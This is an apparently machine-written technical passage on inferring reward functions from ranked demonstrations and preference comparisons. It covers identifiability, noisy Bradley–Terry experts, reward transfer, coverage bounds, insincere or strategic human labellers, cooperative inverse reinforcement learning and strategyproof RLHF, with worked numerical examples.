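Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the most. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. The expert prefers the step with probability P = exp(βr)/(1 + exp(βr)), so its reward is

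r = (1/β) log(P/(1 − P)).

If β = 1 and the expert prefers a step to nothing 73% of the time, the step's reward is 1. When the expert compares whole trajectories, the same calculation gives only the differences between their total rewards, not how each total divides among the steps.

Real systems rarely include comparisons between a step and nothing. T-REX, for example, compares pieces of equal length. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out that, without discounting, adding a constant to every step's reward then raises both sums equally, so it changes no answer, even when answers are noisy. If the true reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches its goal, a reward of +1 per step fits the data equally well, but a robot trained on it would avoid the goal for as long as possible. In their experiments with tasks of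 this kind, learning from summed rewards failed badly until they added a workaround. Forcing every attempt to last equally long also avoids the problem.

When each fragment is a single step, the ranking also leaves the discount factor undetermined, because discounting begins only with the second step. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known early work on fine-tuning language models from human preferences used single-step fragments.

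How much a complete, error-free ranking of fragments leaves undetermined depends on the environment. Suppose a robot can repeat two actions forever, with rewards of 1 and 1.9, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Taking the first action twice earns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, the same as taking the second once. When the expert ranks these fragments as equal, that fixes the ratio between the two rewards, so only their overall scale stays unknown. But if the robot takes one rewarded step and then earns nothing more, any positive reward for that step fits the ranking.

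### Why an expert's errors can be informative

Three outcomes might be worth 0, 1 and 10, or 0, 1 and 1.5. If no trajectory can contain more than one of them, a complete ranking is the same in both cases.

| | Worth 0, 1 and 10 | Worth 0, 1 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free order | worst, middle, best | worst, middle, best |
| Average value of an even gamble between best and worst | 5 | 0.75 |
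| Better choice | the gamble | the middle outcome for certain |
| Chance that a Bradley–Terry expert ranks middle above worst | 73% | 73% |
| Chance that a Bradley–Terry expert ranks best above middle | 99.99% | 62% |

An expert who never makes mistakes gives the same answers in both cases, however often the learner asks. The learner gets only *ordinal* information from these answers, meaning the order of the outcomes, but deciding whether to gamble requires *cardinal* information, meaning the size of the gaps between them. An expert whose errors follow the Bradley–Terry model reveals the gaps unintentionally, because the error rate depends on their size. The learner can ask the expert to compare the best and middle outcomes many times, and use how often each is preferred to calculate whether the gap is 9 or 0.5.

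Knox and colleagues use a similar case to prove that error-free comparisons need not determine the best policy. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one is equally likely to lead to a win or to a loss of 10. The three outcomes rank in the same order whether a win is worth 11 or 9. But the risky action averages +0.5 and is the better choice if a win is worth 11, whereas it averages −0.5 and the safe action is better if a win is worth 9.

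They also show that short fragments can cause this problem in a deterministic environment. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in one hard step with a reward of −10, or in two easier steps. If each easier step has a reward of −4, the longer route is better, with a total of −8. If each has a reward of −6, the longer route totals −12 and the short one is better. An expert who compares single steps prefers an easier step to the hard one in both cases. Comparing the two complete routes would show which is better.

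### Why learners should not rely on those errors

Skalse and colleagues warn that the results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data. When the best and middle outcomes differ in reward by 9, a Bradley–Terry expert ranks the middle one higher about once in 8,100 comparisons. Measuring that rate would require asking the same question tens of thousands of times.

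Human errors may also be unrelated to the size of the gap. Suppose an expert loses concentration and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whichever outcomes are being compared. If the expert compares all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit spaces the outcomes evenly, at about 0, 1.6 and 3.3. The size of these gaps depends only on the expert's error rate, so the fit gives the even gamble the same value as the middle outcome, whether the best outcome is really worth 10 or 1.5.

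Many learners never observe an error rate, because an expert who ranks a set of demonstrations once gives only one answer for each pair. The T-REX tests with online workers used only the majority answer for each pair and discarded how the votes were split. With one consistent answer per pair, the gaps in the learned reward come from the fitting rule. If each of the three outcomes has its own weight, the largest-margin fit also spaces their rewards evenly.

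### Ranking gambles

Asking directly about gambles is a more reliable way to obtain cardinal information. The learner can offer the expert a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The expert should be indifferent at p = 0.1 if the outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, and at p = 2/3 if they are worth 0, 1 and 1.5. A first question at p = 0.5 distinguishes the two cases, and each further question can halve the remaining range, so seven questions locate the indifference point to within 1/128.

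This is the idea behind the utility theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Skalse and colleagues use to prove Theorem 3.12. A complete ranking of lotteries determines the return of every possible trajectory, except for the choice of zero point and unit. That is enough to choose a policy in the same environment. When actions have uncertain results, each policy is a lottery over trajectories, so a ranking of all lotteries includes a ranking of all policies.

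However, the learner can infer correct values from gambles only if the expert judges them by their average return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people are often sensitive to risk. When the best outcome is worth 10, a cautious expert might accept the gamble only if p is at least 0.2, and the learner would conclude that the best outcome is worth 5.

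### Using the reward in a new environment

People often want to learn a reward in one place and use it in another, such as a simulator and a real building. Suppose that in the training building the coffee robot takes a corner fast, which causes a spill 10% of the time. Two rewards for this step have the same average there:

- **Spills are bad:** +2 without a spill and −8 with one, an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1.
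- **Spills are good:** 0 without a spill and +10 with one, also an average of 1.

If driving slowly is worth 0, both rewards make the fast turn the right choice, so watching an expert take the corner fast cannot show which reward is true. In a new building with a slippery floor, half of all fast turns cause a spill. A fast turn there is worth −3 on average under the first reward and +5 under the second, so a robot with the second reward takes every corner at full speed.

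Skalse and colleagues generalise this in Theorem 4.2. We can choose any target average reward for each action in each state where the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones. Some reward will have exactly those averages in the new environment and the same average as the true reward for every action in the old one. This holds even if the environments differ only slightly. If the chance of a spill rises from 10% to 11%, a reward of −39 without a spill and +361 with one still averages 1 in the old building but 5 in the new one.

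The theorem covers any data that can be calculated from the average future return of each action in each state, which includes demonstrations under the usual models. It doesn't cover comparisons of observed trajectories. An expert can rank a trip without a spill above an otherwise identical trip with one, which rules out the second reward. Rankings therefore have an advantage over demonstrations for learning a goal that carries over to other settings.

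The problem arises only when the reward can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, the fast turn has a single value, which the average sets at 1. But the robot would then wrongly apply that value on the slippery floor, where the true average is −3. A reward for states can avoid this error if the state includes whether the cup has spilled.

In a new environment, steps that were impossible before may become possible, and the ranked demonstrations contain no information about their rewards. An error-free ranking may also be enough in a simulator where every action works as planned but inadequate in a real building, where the robot has to weigh risks.

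A shaped reward can also favor the wrong route when the discount factor changes. If the hall in the coffee example has a potential of 100 instead of 10, the shaped rewards on that route are +90 and −90. At γ = 0.9 the return is still 9, so no comparison of whole trips from the kitchen can rule this reward out. At γ = 0.95 the hall route's return is 90 − 0.95 × 90 = 4.5, below the 6.75 for the terrace, although under the original reward the hall route is worth 9.5 and is still better. Comparing trips that start in the hall with trips that start in the kitchen would rule out the shaped reward, because a potential leaves such comparisons unchanged only if it is equal at all starting states.

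Skalse and Abate prove that these problems can be severe for demonstrations. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale with a maximum of 1. For the standard models of a demonstrator, every group of rewards that fit the data equally well contains two whose distance in the new setting reaches 1. This holds after any change in the discount factor, however small, as long as actions affect what happens next. It also holds if the transition probabilities change in just one state. The theorems describe the worst case, and a learner that favours simple rewards may do much better, but the data do not guarantee it. Learning from several different environments can reduce the ambiguity.

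### A condition for beating the demonstrations

A learner may not need the exact reward if the aim is only to outperform the demonstrations. In their 2019 paper on automatically ranked demonstrations, Brown and colleagues give a sufficient condition. They write the true reward as the learned one plus an error:

r\*(s) = w · φ(s) + e(s),

where the absolute values of the weights w add up to at most 1. Let J(D | r\*) be the average true return of the demonstrations, π\* the best policy under the true reward, and π̂ the policy that the learner ends up with. According to their Theorem 1, π̂ is certain to beat the demonstrations' average if

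J(π\* | r\*) − J(D | r\*) > max |Φ(π\*) − Φ(π̂)| + 2 max |e(s)| / (1 − γ).

The left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible return. The first term on the right, the policy term, is the largest difference between the two policies in the average discounted total of any feature. The second term covers errors in the reward.

If the discount factor is 0.9 and the reward is wrong by at most 0.05 in any state, the second term is 2 × 0.05/0.1 = 1. The demonstrations' average return must therefore fall short of the best possible return by more than 1 plus the policy term. If the best possible return is 8 and the policy term is 0.3, the average must be below 6.7.

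The factor of 2 allows for the worst case, in which the learned reward is 0.05 too low in every state that the best policy visits and 0.05 too high in every state that the learner's policy visits. Each of these errors adds up to 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrations are poor, since they leave more room for improvement.

The policy term is hard to use in practice because calculating it requires knowing the best policy. If the agent fully optimises the learned reward, a small change to the proof removes the term. The agent's policy then scores at least as well as π\* under the learned reward, so only the reward errors can make it worse than π\* under the true reward. If training ends before the learned reward is fully optimised, the shortfall under that reward can replace the policy term.

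A correct ranking does not itself limit the reward error. Suppose a parcel is worth 1 and a broken vase −6, but the learner has settled on 1 and −3, which reproduces the order of the original four trips. Rescaling the learned reward to fit as closely as possible gives 1.75 and −5.25, which is still wrong by 0.75 for each event. With γ = 0.9, the condition guarantees an improvement only if the demonstrations fall short by more than 15 parcels, but a robot that delivered one parcel at every step for ever would earn only 10. In states that no demonstration visits, the error could be larger.

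A reward can also fail the condition and still lead to the best route, as the shaped coffee reward does even though it is off by as much as 10 on a single step. A learner can therefore beat its demonstrations without meeting the condition, but a good fit to the ranking doesn't show that it will beat them.

### Coverage with limited data

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, derive a guarantee for a fixed set of n compared pairs. The attempts have T steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the learned policy's return falls short of the best by at most about

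T² √(C/n).

The number C measures *coverage*. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often the recorded attempts do. If the best policy always turns left at a certain door but the recorded robot did so on only one trip in 50, C is at least 50. If the recorded robot never turned left there, C is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

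Coverage applies to individual steps, so no single attempt has to be good overall. One trip may handle the door well and another may approach the desk well, and the learner can combine them into a better trip than either. This is one way to surpass every demonstration, but the data must already contain the right actions.

The guarantee applies to a cautious algorithm called OPAC. OPAC evaluates a policy by searching for rewards and value estimates that fit the data well but make the policy look poor compared with the recorded behaviour. Relying on steps that are rare in the data therefore raises a policy's estimated value very little. T-REX has no such safeguard, so the guarantee doesn't extend to it.

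Ren and Xie also assume that the pairs are independent, that the answers follow a known Bradley–Terry model, and that the true reward is among the learner's candidates. Their bound includes constants for the comparison model, which they treat as fixed. Those constants matter because when repeated comparisons of a pair almost always give the same answer, they carry little information about the size of the reward gap.

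Part of the difficulty comes from judging whole trajectories instead of single steps. Ren and Xie prove that when n trajectories of T steps each receive a numerical score, rather than being compared, no method can in general guarantee a shortfall smaller than one proportional to T²/√n. Their proof uses a task with two actions, no randomness and good coverage, so the difficulty lies entirely in working out step rewards from totals. The number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows with T⁴, compared with a known lower limit of T³ when the learner sees the reward at every step.

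With T = 10, C = 4 and 10,000 pairs, the formula gives a shortfall of 2 out of a possible 10, and halving it takes 40,000 pairs. With 66 pairs, the most that T-REX had for an Atari game, the formula gives about 25, more than the largest possible return. The omitted constants make these figures rough, but the theory does not explain why T-REX worked as well as it did with so few comparisons.

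## What the expert's cooperation must consist of

Guarantees for learning from comparisons assume that the expert's answers depend on the true reward. If the expert ranks the demonstrations by another goal, or lies about their order, more comparisons only make the learner more certain of the wrong reward.

### The parts of cooperation

A cooperative expert ranks by the goal the learner should pursue, reports that order sincerely, and applies the same standard to every trajectory. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. An expert who is paid a bonus per parcel may sincerely prefer the trips that deliver the most parcels, even though the company also wants its vases intact. A disgruntled employee may know what the company wants and report the reverse order.

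A robot should not automatically adopt even a loyal expert's desires as its own goals. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person whose morning behaviour shows a desire for coffee. The robot should help that person get coffee rather than want coffee for itself.

Suppose one broken vase really cancels out the value of six delivered parcels, and four experts rank the five delivery trips. Trip A delivers three parcels and trip C delivers two, and neither breaks a vase. Trip B delivers four and trip E delivers six, and each breaks one vase. Trip D delivers five and breaks three vases.

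| Expert | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Cooperative and well informed | A, C, E, B, D |
| Sincere, but cares only about parcels | E, D, B, A, C |
| Reverses the true order | D, B, E, C, A |
| Cooperative, but cannot see breakages | E, D, B, A, C |

The expert who cares only about parcels and the one who cannot see breakages give the same ranking, so the ranking does not show whether the expert has a private goal or has made an honest mistake. A better camera angle would correct only the mistake.

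A shifting standard can be just as hard to notice. Suppose that in the morning the expert applies a penalty of six parcels per vase and ranks C above B. By the afternoon a backlog has built up, so the expert counts only parcels and ranks E above C. A penalty between two and four parcels per vase explains both rankings, so they don't contradict each other. The largest-margin fit gives a penalty of three, which the expert never used. Asking the expert to compare C and E in both sessions would have exposed the change, because the expert would have preferred C in the morning and E in the afternoon.

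Some people may have no settled standard. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from the context. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training language models on people's judgements.) In two datasets, they found that the inconsistency was systematic, leaning in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Averaging over more annotators of the same kind would not remove this kind of error.

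Cooperation is also separate from competence. An expert who wants to mislead the learner must know the correct ranking to reverse it reliably. Without that knowledge, the expert's rankings would be closer to random, which would slow learning without pushing the learner toward any particular reward function.

An expert may also choose examples in order to teach. This isn't necessary for cooperation, but it changes what the learner should conclude from the examples.

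### Why one ranking cannot establish sincerity

The Bradley–Terry model can allow for insincere experts if the reliability of their answers can be negative. Let α be the learner's *trust* in the expert. The probability that the expert ranks τⱼ above τᵢ is then

P(τᵢ ≺ τⱼ) = σ(α × (J(τⱼ) − J(τᵢ))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

When trust is positive, the expert usually ranks the trajectory with the higher return first. When trust is zero, both orders are equally likely, and when it is negative, the expert usually ranks the one with the lower return first.

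The probability of each answer depends only on the product of the trust α and the difference in return. Reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of the difference, so reversing the sign of α as well leaves the product and every probability unchanged.

In the delivery example, the ranking A, C, B, D could come from a helpful expert if the goal assigns +1 per parcel and −3 per vase. A has a return of 3 and C a return of 2, so with a trust of 1 the expert ranks A above C with probability σ(1 × 1), or 73%. The ranking could also come from a saboteur if the goal assigns −1 per parcel and +3 per vase. A and C then have returns of −3 and −2, and with a trust of −1 the probability is σ(−1 × −1), again 73%. The two explanations also give the same probability as each other for every other pair.

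Neither more comparisons nor a consistency test would show whether the expert is helping or sabotaging, because a saboteur who consistently reverses the ranking gives the same answers as a reliable helper with the opposite goal. If an expert at a delivery company ranks intact vases above smashed ones, we assume the expert is helping because we already know that delivery companies don't want their vases smashed. At a glass recycling plant, where smashing vases is the job, the same ranking would suggest sabotage.

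Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version for behaviour of any kind. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns a reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Define the opposite planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

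(−p)(−R) = p(R),

so a person who pursues R competently and a person who works against −R behave identically. Seeing the person in more situations doesn't separate the two explanations. Nor does a preference for simple explanations, because describing −p and −R takes only slightly more code than describing p and R. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as a person with no goals whose planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

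Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the person's goals or rationality that cannot be inferred from observation alone. For a ranking, the usual assumption is that α is positive, which is implicit in every method that fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

### Estimating trust across several experts

Several experts who share a goal can provide evidence about one another. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) learn a separate trust value for each expert together with a single reward function. If an expert's answers agree with the reward learned so far, training raises that expert's trust value. If the answers are unrelated to it, the value tends towards zero and the expert loses influence. If they consistently oppose it, the value becomes negative and the learner inverts the answers.

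Comparisons from several experts can provably determine the reward and each expert's trust value under two conditions. The comparisons must link all the trajectories, directly or through a chain of others. The experts must also be linked, where two experts are linked if they have both judged a pair of trajectories whose returns differ. These conditions leave open the scale of the reward, a constant added to every return, and the sign. Dividing all trust values by the largest fixes the scale, and the constant never affects a comparison, but the sign remains undetermined however many answers the experts give.

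Hosseini and colleagues settle the sign of the reward by starting training with equal trust in every expert and a reward of zero for every trajectory. The first update therefore works like an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit in which each expert has equal weight, so the larger group of experts who agree with each other determines the sign. Later updates raise the trust in experts who agree with this reward and lower it for the others, which reinforces the initial choice.

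They tested this with simulated experts who judged separate sets of pairs. The table shows how often 200 training runs ended with a reward in the right direction, meaning that its correlation with the true reward was above 0.5.

| Experts | Reward starts at zero | Reward starts with large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
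| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

Initializing the reward with large random values gives it a direction before any expert has answered, and training then treats the experts who happen to agree with that direction as reliable. If the reward is initialized at zero, it follows the majority of experts, even when that majority is adversarial. In tests of all 66 mixtures of ten experts, initializing at zero led to the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, but the result was close to chance when the two groups were equal in size.

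The method also improved the behaviour of simulated robots. With three reliable experts and one adversary, an agent that had to sweep an object into a hole succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. The best competing method succeeded roughly half as often, and a standard method that treats everyone as equally reliable had a success rate near zero. In a running task, the agent's return was about 800, compared with at most 570 for the competing methods.

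An adversary who consistently gave wrong answers was more useful than an expert who answered at random, because the learner could reverse the adversary's answers. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, the learner achieved a return of 263 with two reliable and three random experts. Replacing one of the random experts with an adversary raised the return to 533. The advantage disappeared with more feedback.

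These robot experiments go beyond what the theorem covers, because no two experts judged the same pair and only the shared reward network connected their answers. The experts were also programs with a fixed trust level for all questions, whereas real saboteurs can lie on some questions and not others. When the simulated adversary reversed its preferences half of the time, its learned trust settled near zero, so the learner mostly ignored its answers. Someone who is honest about parcels but lies about vases doesn't fit the model, since no single trust value describes both kinds of answer.

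Negative trust is also dangerous when experts honestly disagree. Suppose three people judge a robot's route through an office by its speed, and a wheelchair user judges it by whether the corridor stays clear. If the fast routes tend to block the corridor, the learner may treat the wheelchair user as an adversary, reverse their answers, and reward blocked corridors. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's answers could override valid preferences.

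With one expert, the method reduces to an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The expert's trust starts at 1 because trust is scaled so that the largest value is 1, and a sole expert is automatically the majority. With two experts who contradict each other, the method can detect the conflict but cannot determine which expert is right.

### Anchors outside the ranking

Something other than the expert's answers has to determine the sign, and Hosseini and colleagues leave such external anchors to future work. The simplest would be a comparison with a known answer. Everyone at the delivery company agrees that trip A is better than trip D, so an expert who ranks D higher is either careless or hostile. A few such pairs can rule out carelessness, because an honest expert who answers correctly 90% of the time has less than a 1% chance of getting most of five known pairs wrong.

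Companies that hire annotators already use checks of this kind. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists contracts, performance tests and "gold standard" questions, and proposes an alternative for anonymous users, who won't take a test. The system shows a user answers from two language models, one known to be better, and the user's choice indicates how good an annotator they are. For a robot, the two attempts could come from a fully trained policy and an early, worse version of it.

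Checking the expert's rankings against pairs with known answers works best if the expert treats all questions alike. A saboteur who recognises the test questions can answer them honestly and lie elsewhere, and questions with the most obvious answers are the easiest to recognise. Pairs with known answers also cover only what people already agree on. They can test whether the expert is honest about broken vases, but not about how many parcels a vase is worth, which is the question the company consulted the expert to answer.

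Payment can encourage honesty even when nobody knows the right answers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), schemes such as peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum can make it profitable to report subjective opinions honestly. But these schemes compare each person's answers with other people's, so they don't work for a lone expert.

### A game in which helping pays

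Another approach is to assume cooperation and work out how it should affect the expert's behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this with *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a game between a human and a robot. Both players act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible value. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the highest expected return.

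"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" contrasts the human and robot in its game with an employer and employee. An employer has to provide incentives because the employee has personal desires. The robot has no desires beyond maximizing the human's reward, and lacks only information about the reward parameters θ. The human's return depends on what the robot does later, so the human gains from making θ clear and needs no separate reward for teaching.

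Their example concerns paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. First the human makes two items while the robot watches. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples:

- **Two staples:** The human earns 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, the most possible in that round. A robot that expects people to maximise their immediate reward concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92.
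- **One of each:** The human earns 1. The robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51.

The human gives up 0.02 to gain more than 4. In general, making two staples yields a total of 92 × (1 − θ) and making one of each yields 51, so the mixed choice is better once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, it stays better up to 51/92, or about 0.55. A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only at exactly 0.5.

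"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proves that demonstrating expert behaviour is not always the best response to a robot that expects it (Theorem 3). Designers should therefore expect experienced users to break ordinary inverse reinforcement learning's assumption that demonstrations show expert behaviour. In a simulated navigation task, an expert demonstration went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration also visited another good area. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, robots lost less return when they learned from teaching demonstrations than from expert ones.

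In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found that a human can teach a robot by waiting. In their simulated kitchen, the human wants either a sandwich, made from two units of bread and one of meat, or a soup, made from one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot begins by preparing meat, which both recipes need. In the optimal solution, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Waiting wastes time, but the robot can infer from it that the human wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes.

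With four possible recipes, simulated humans who taught this way got the right meal more than 90% of the time, even when they made random errors. Those who ignored the robot's need to learn succeeded about 70% of the time without errors and 40% with them. Malik and colleagues' only evidence that real people teach this way was a very preliminary pilot study.

The optimal solution also assumes that the players have agreed on how to interpret each other's actions. If a person stands idle to signal that they want a sandwich, a robot that doesn't know the convention will see only that they are idle. And the game assumes that the players share a payoff, so it doesn't protect against an expert who wants something else.

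### Literal and pedagogic demonstrations

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the robot wrongly assumes that the human is teaching, or wrongly assumes the opposite. They define four players:

- **Literal human (H₀):** simply pursues the goal.
- **Literal robot (R₀):** responds as well as possible to a literal human.
- **Pedagogic human (H₁):** acts to teach the literal robot, and does at least as well with it as the literal human does.
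- **Pedagogic robot (R₁):** responds as well as possible to a pedagogic human.

Suppose a robot watches someone walk to a building and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal human is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic human takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes the human is literal becomes a little more inclined to think the grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes the human is pedagogic becomes nearly sure of it, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

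Let U(H, R) be the payoff that human H and robot R share. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The proof has one line for each inequality:

1. U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
2. U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well as H₀ with R₀.
3. U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

The pedagogic robot, which assumes the human is teaching, gets the highest payoff when it is right and the lowest when it is wrong. The literal robot's two payoffs fall in between, and it does no worse with a teacher than with a literal human. Taking a teacher literally is therefore never worse than assuming that a literal human is teaching.

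Milli and Dragan tested this on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. The participants moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others were told that a learner would watch their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that they would earn money for the learner's points too. This teaching group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles several times.

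As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot identified the reward less accurately with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But when both robots learned from the teaching group, the literal robot did slightly better, which is the reverse of what the theorem predicts. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that the pedagogic robot showed no advantage even under the conditions it was designed for.

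One reason is that people varied. The literal model fit 89.7% of the literal group better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been more accurate in that simulation, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody identified.

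A blend of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teaching group's behaviour much better than either alone, but a robot that used the blend inferred the reward no more accurately. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with an example of nine observations and two possible goals. One model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as a second model does, but it assigns a probability of 12.5% to the correct set of goals, compared with 14.8% for the second. (These figures correct a slip in an exponent in the published proof.) The first model predicts better on actions that already identify the goal, but worse on the ambiguous action, where inference depends on the model.

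### Literal and pedagogic rankings

That experiment used demonstrations, where a person can choose any path. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a comparison as a person's choice between two trajectories that someone else has selected. A literal ranker puts the trajectory with the higher return first, while a pedagogic ranker needs some further freedom, such as choosing which trajectories to rank.

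Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 1, 3 or 5 parcels, each equally likely, and the expert will rank one pair of trips. Comparing C with B shows whether the penalty is above 2, and comparing C with E shows whether it is above 4. A literal expert ranks whichever pair comes up. A pedagogic expert picks the more helpful one:

- If the penalty is 1, the expert ranks B above C, which leaves no other possibility.
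- If it is 5, the expert ranks C above E, which also settles the matter.
- If it is 3, neither pair is enough. Ranking C above B leaves 3 and 5, and ranking E above C leaves 1 and 3.

A pedagogic learner can resolve the last case. If the expert ranks C above B, the learner infers that the penalty is 3, because an expert with a penalty of 5 would have shown C and E instead. A literal learner cannot determine whether the penalty is 3 or 5.

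The error in the table is the sum, over the three penalties, of the squared difference between the learner's probability and the truth. A learner that is certain and right scores 0, one that splits its probability evenly between the right penalty and a wrong one scores 0.5, and one that is certain and wrong scores 2.

| Expert | Learner | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
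| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.33 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.67 |

The order matches Milli and Dragan's theorem, which covers any game with a shared payoff. The errors are largest when a pedagogic learner sees a pair that nobody chose. If the penalty is 5 and the pair is C and B, the learner assigns probability 1 to a penalty of 3. The robot will then break a vase to deliver four more parcels, a loss of 1 under the true reward. Standard ranking methods such as T-REX are literal, since they infer nothing from the choice of trajectories. A literal learner is the safer default unless the expert selected the examples to teach.

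An expert could also teach by ranking trips insincerely. Suppose the true penalty for breaking a vase is 3.9 parcels. An honest expert adds E to the original four trips and ranks it just above C, since E's return is 2.1 and C's is 2. The largest-margin fit then gives a penalty of 3.5, so the robot will break three vases to deliver eleven more parcels, a true loss of 0.7 parcels. If the expert claims that C is better than E, the fitted penalty rises to 5 and the robot leaves the vases alone. The false ranking leads to better behaviour here, but it rules out the true reward and would mislead a learner with a different fitting rule. An expert who wants to help without lying can rank a more informative pair of trips.

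Published work on pedagogic comparisons has focused on how people explain their preferences. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) models people who give pairwise preferences and also deliberately indicate, partly in words, which features matter for the task. An expert who says "I put C first because of the vase" rules out many rewards that the ranking alone would allow.

### Experts who compete for influence

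When several people with different goals train one system, each may gain by exaggerating their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study labellers who know how the system combines their answers and want the final policy to suit them. A method is *strategyproof* if no labeller can gain by misreporting.

Research has shown that labellers can gain by lying under existing methods. Suppose one person cares only about a robot's speed and another only about quiet. Policy A scores ½ for speed and ½ for quiet, while policy B scores ¾ for speed and 0 for quiet. If both people answer honestly, A has a total value of 1 and B a total of ¾, so a method that maximises the total picks A. But the first person can answer as if quiet were as bad as speed is good. That person's apparent value for A then drops to 0, the totals become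 ½ for A and ¾ for B, and the method picks B. The lie raises that person's actual payoff from ½ to ¾. A method that maximises the payoff of the worst-off labeller can be manipulated in the same way.

A single dishonest labeller can make the method choose a policy that is worth almost nothing to anyone. In another example, one such labeller faces any number of honest ones, who share a moderate preference for a policy that serves them well. The dishonest labeller claims to care as strongly as the method allows about a feature that nobody actually cares about. This claim just outweighs the honest preferences combined, so the method switches to the nearly worthless policy. The liar gains only a tiny amount. This worst case requires an irrelevant feature and honest labellers whose individual preferences are weak.

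Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value. A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. By this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options, and if it uses chance, it must be a mixture of such rules. These rules can produce low total value because they may ignore everyone but one voter or choose between two bad options.

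The proposed remedy estimates each labeller's feature weights separately and uses the median for each feature. If three people's weights are 1, 2 and an exaggerated 100, the median is 2, while the average is about 34. The method then picks the policy with the best worst-case value, to allow for estimation errors. A labeller can still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as the data grow, roughly in proportion to √(d/n) for d features and n comparisons per labeller.

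The remedy requires rewards that are weighted sums of known features. It also assumes that policies can raise or lower each feature independently of the others, which fails if delivering more parcels always puts more vases at risk. Apart from constants, logarithmic factors and a factor for coverage, the policy falls short of the best by up to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term reflects the difference between the median and the average. Going from 10 to 40 labellers halves it, but each labeller must then answer 16 times as many questions to keep the second term from growing. The factor k remains even if all the labellers want the same thing.

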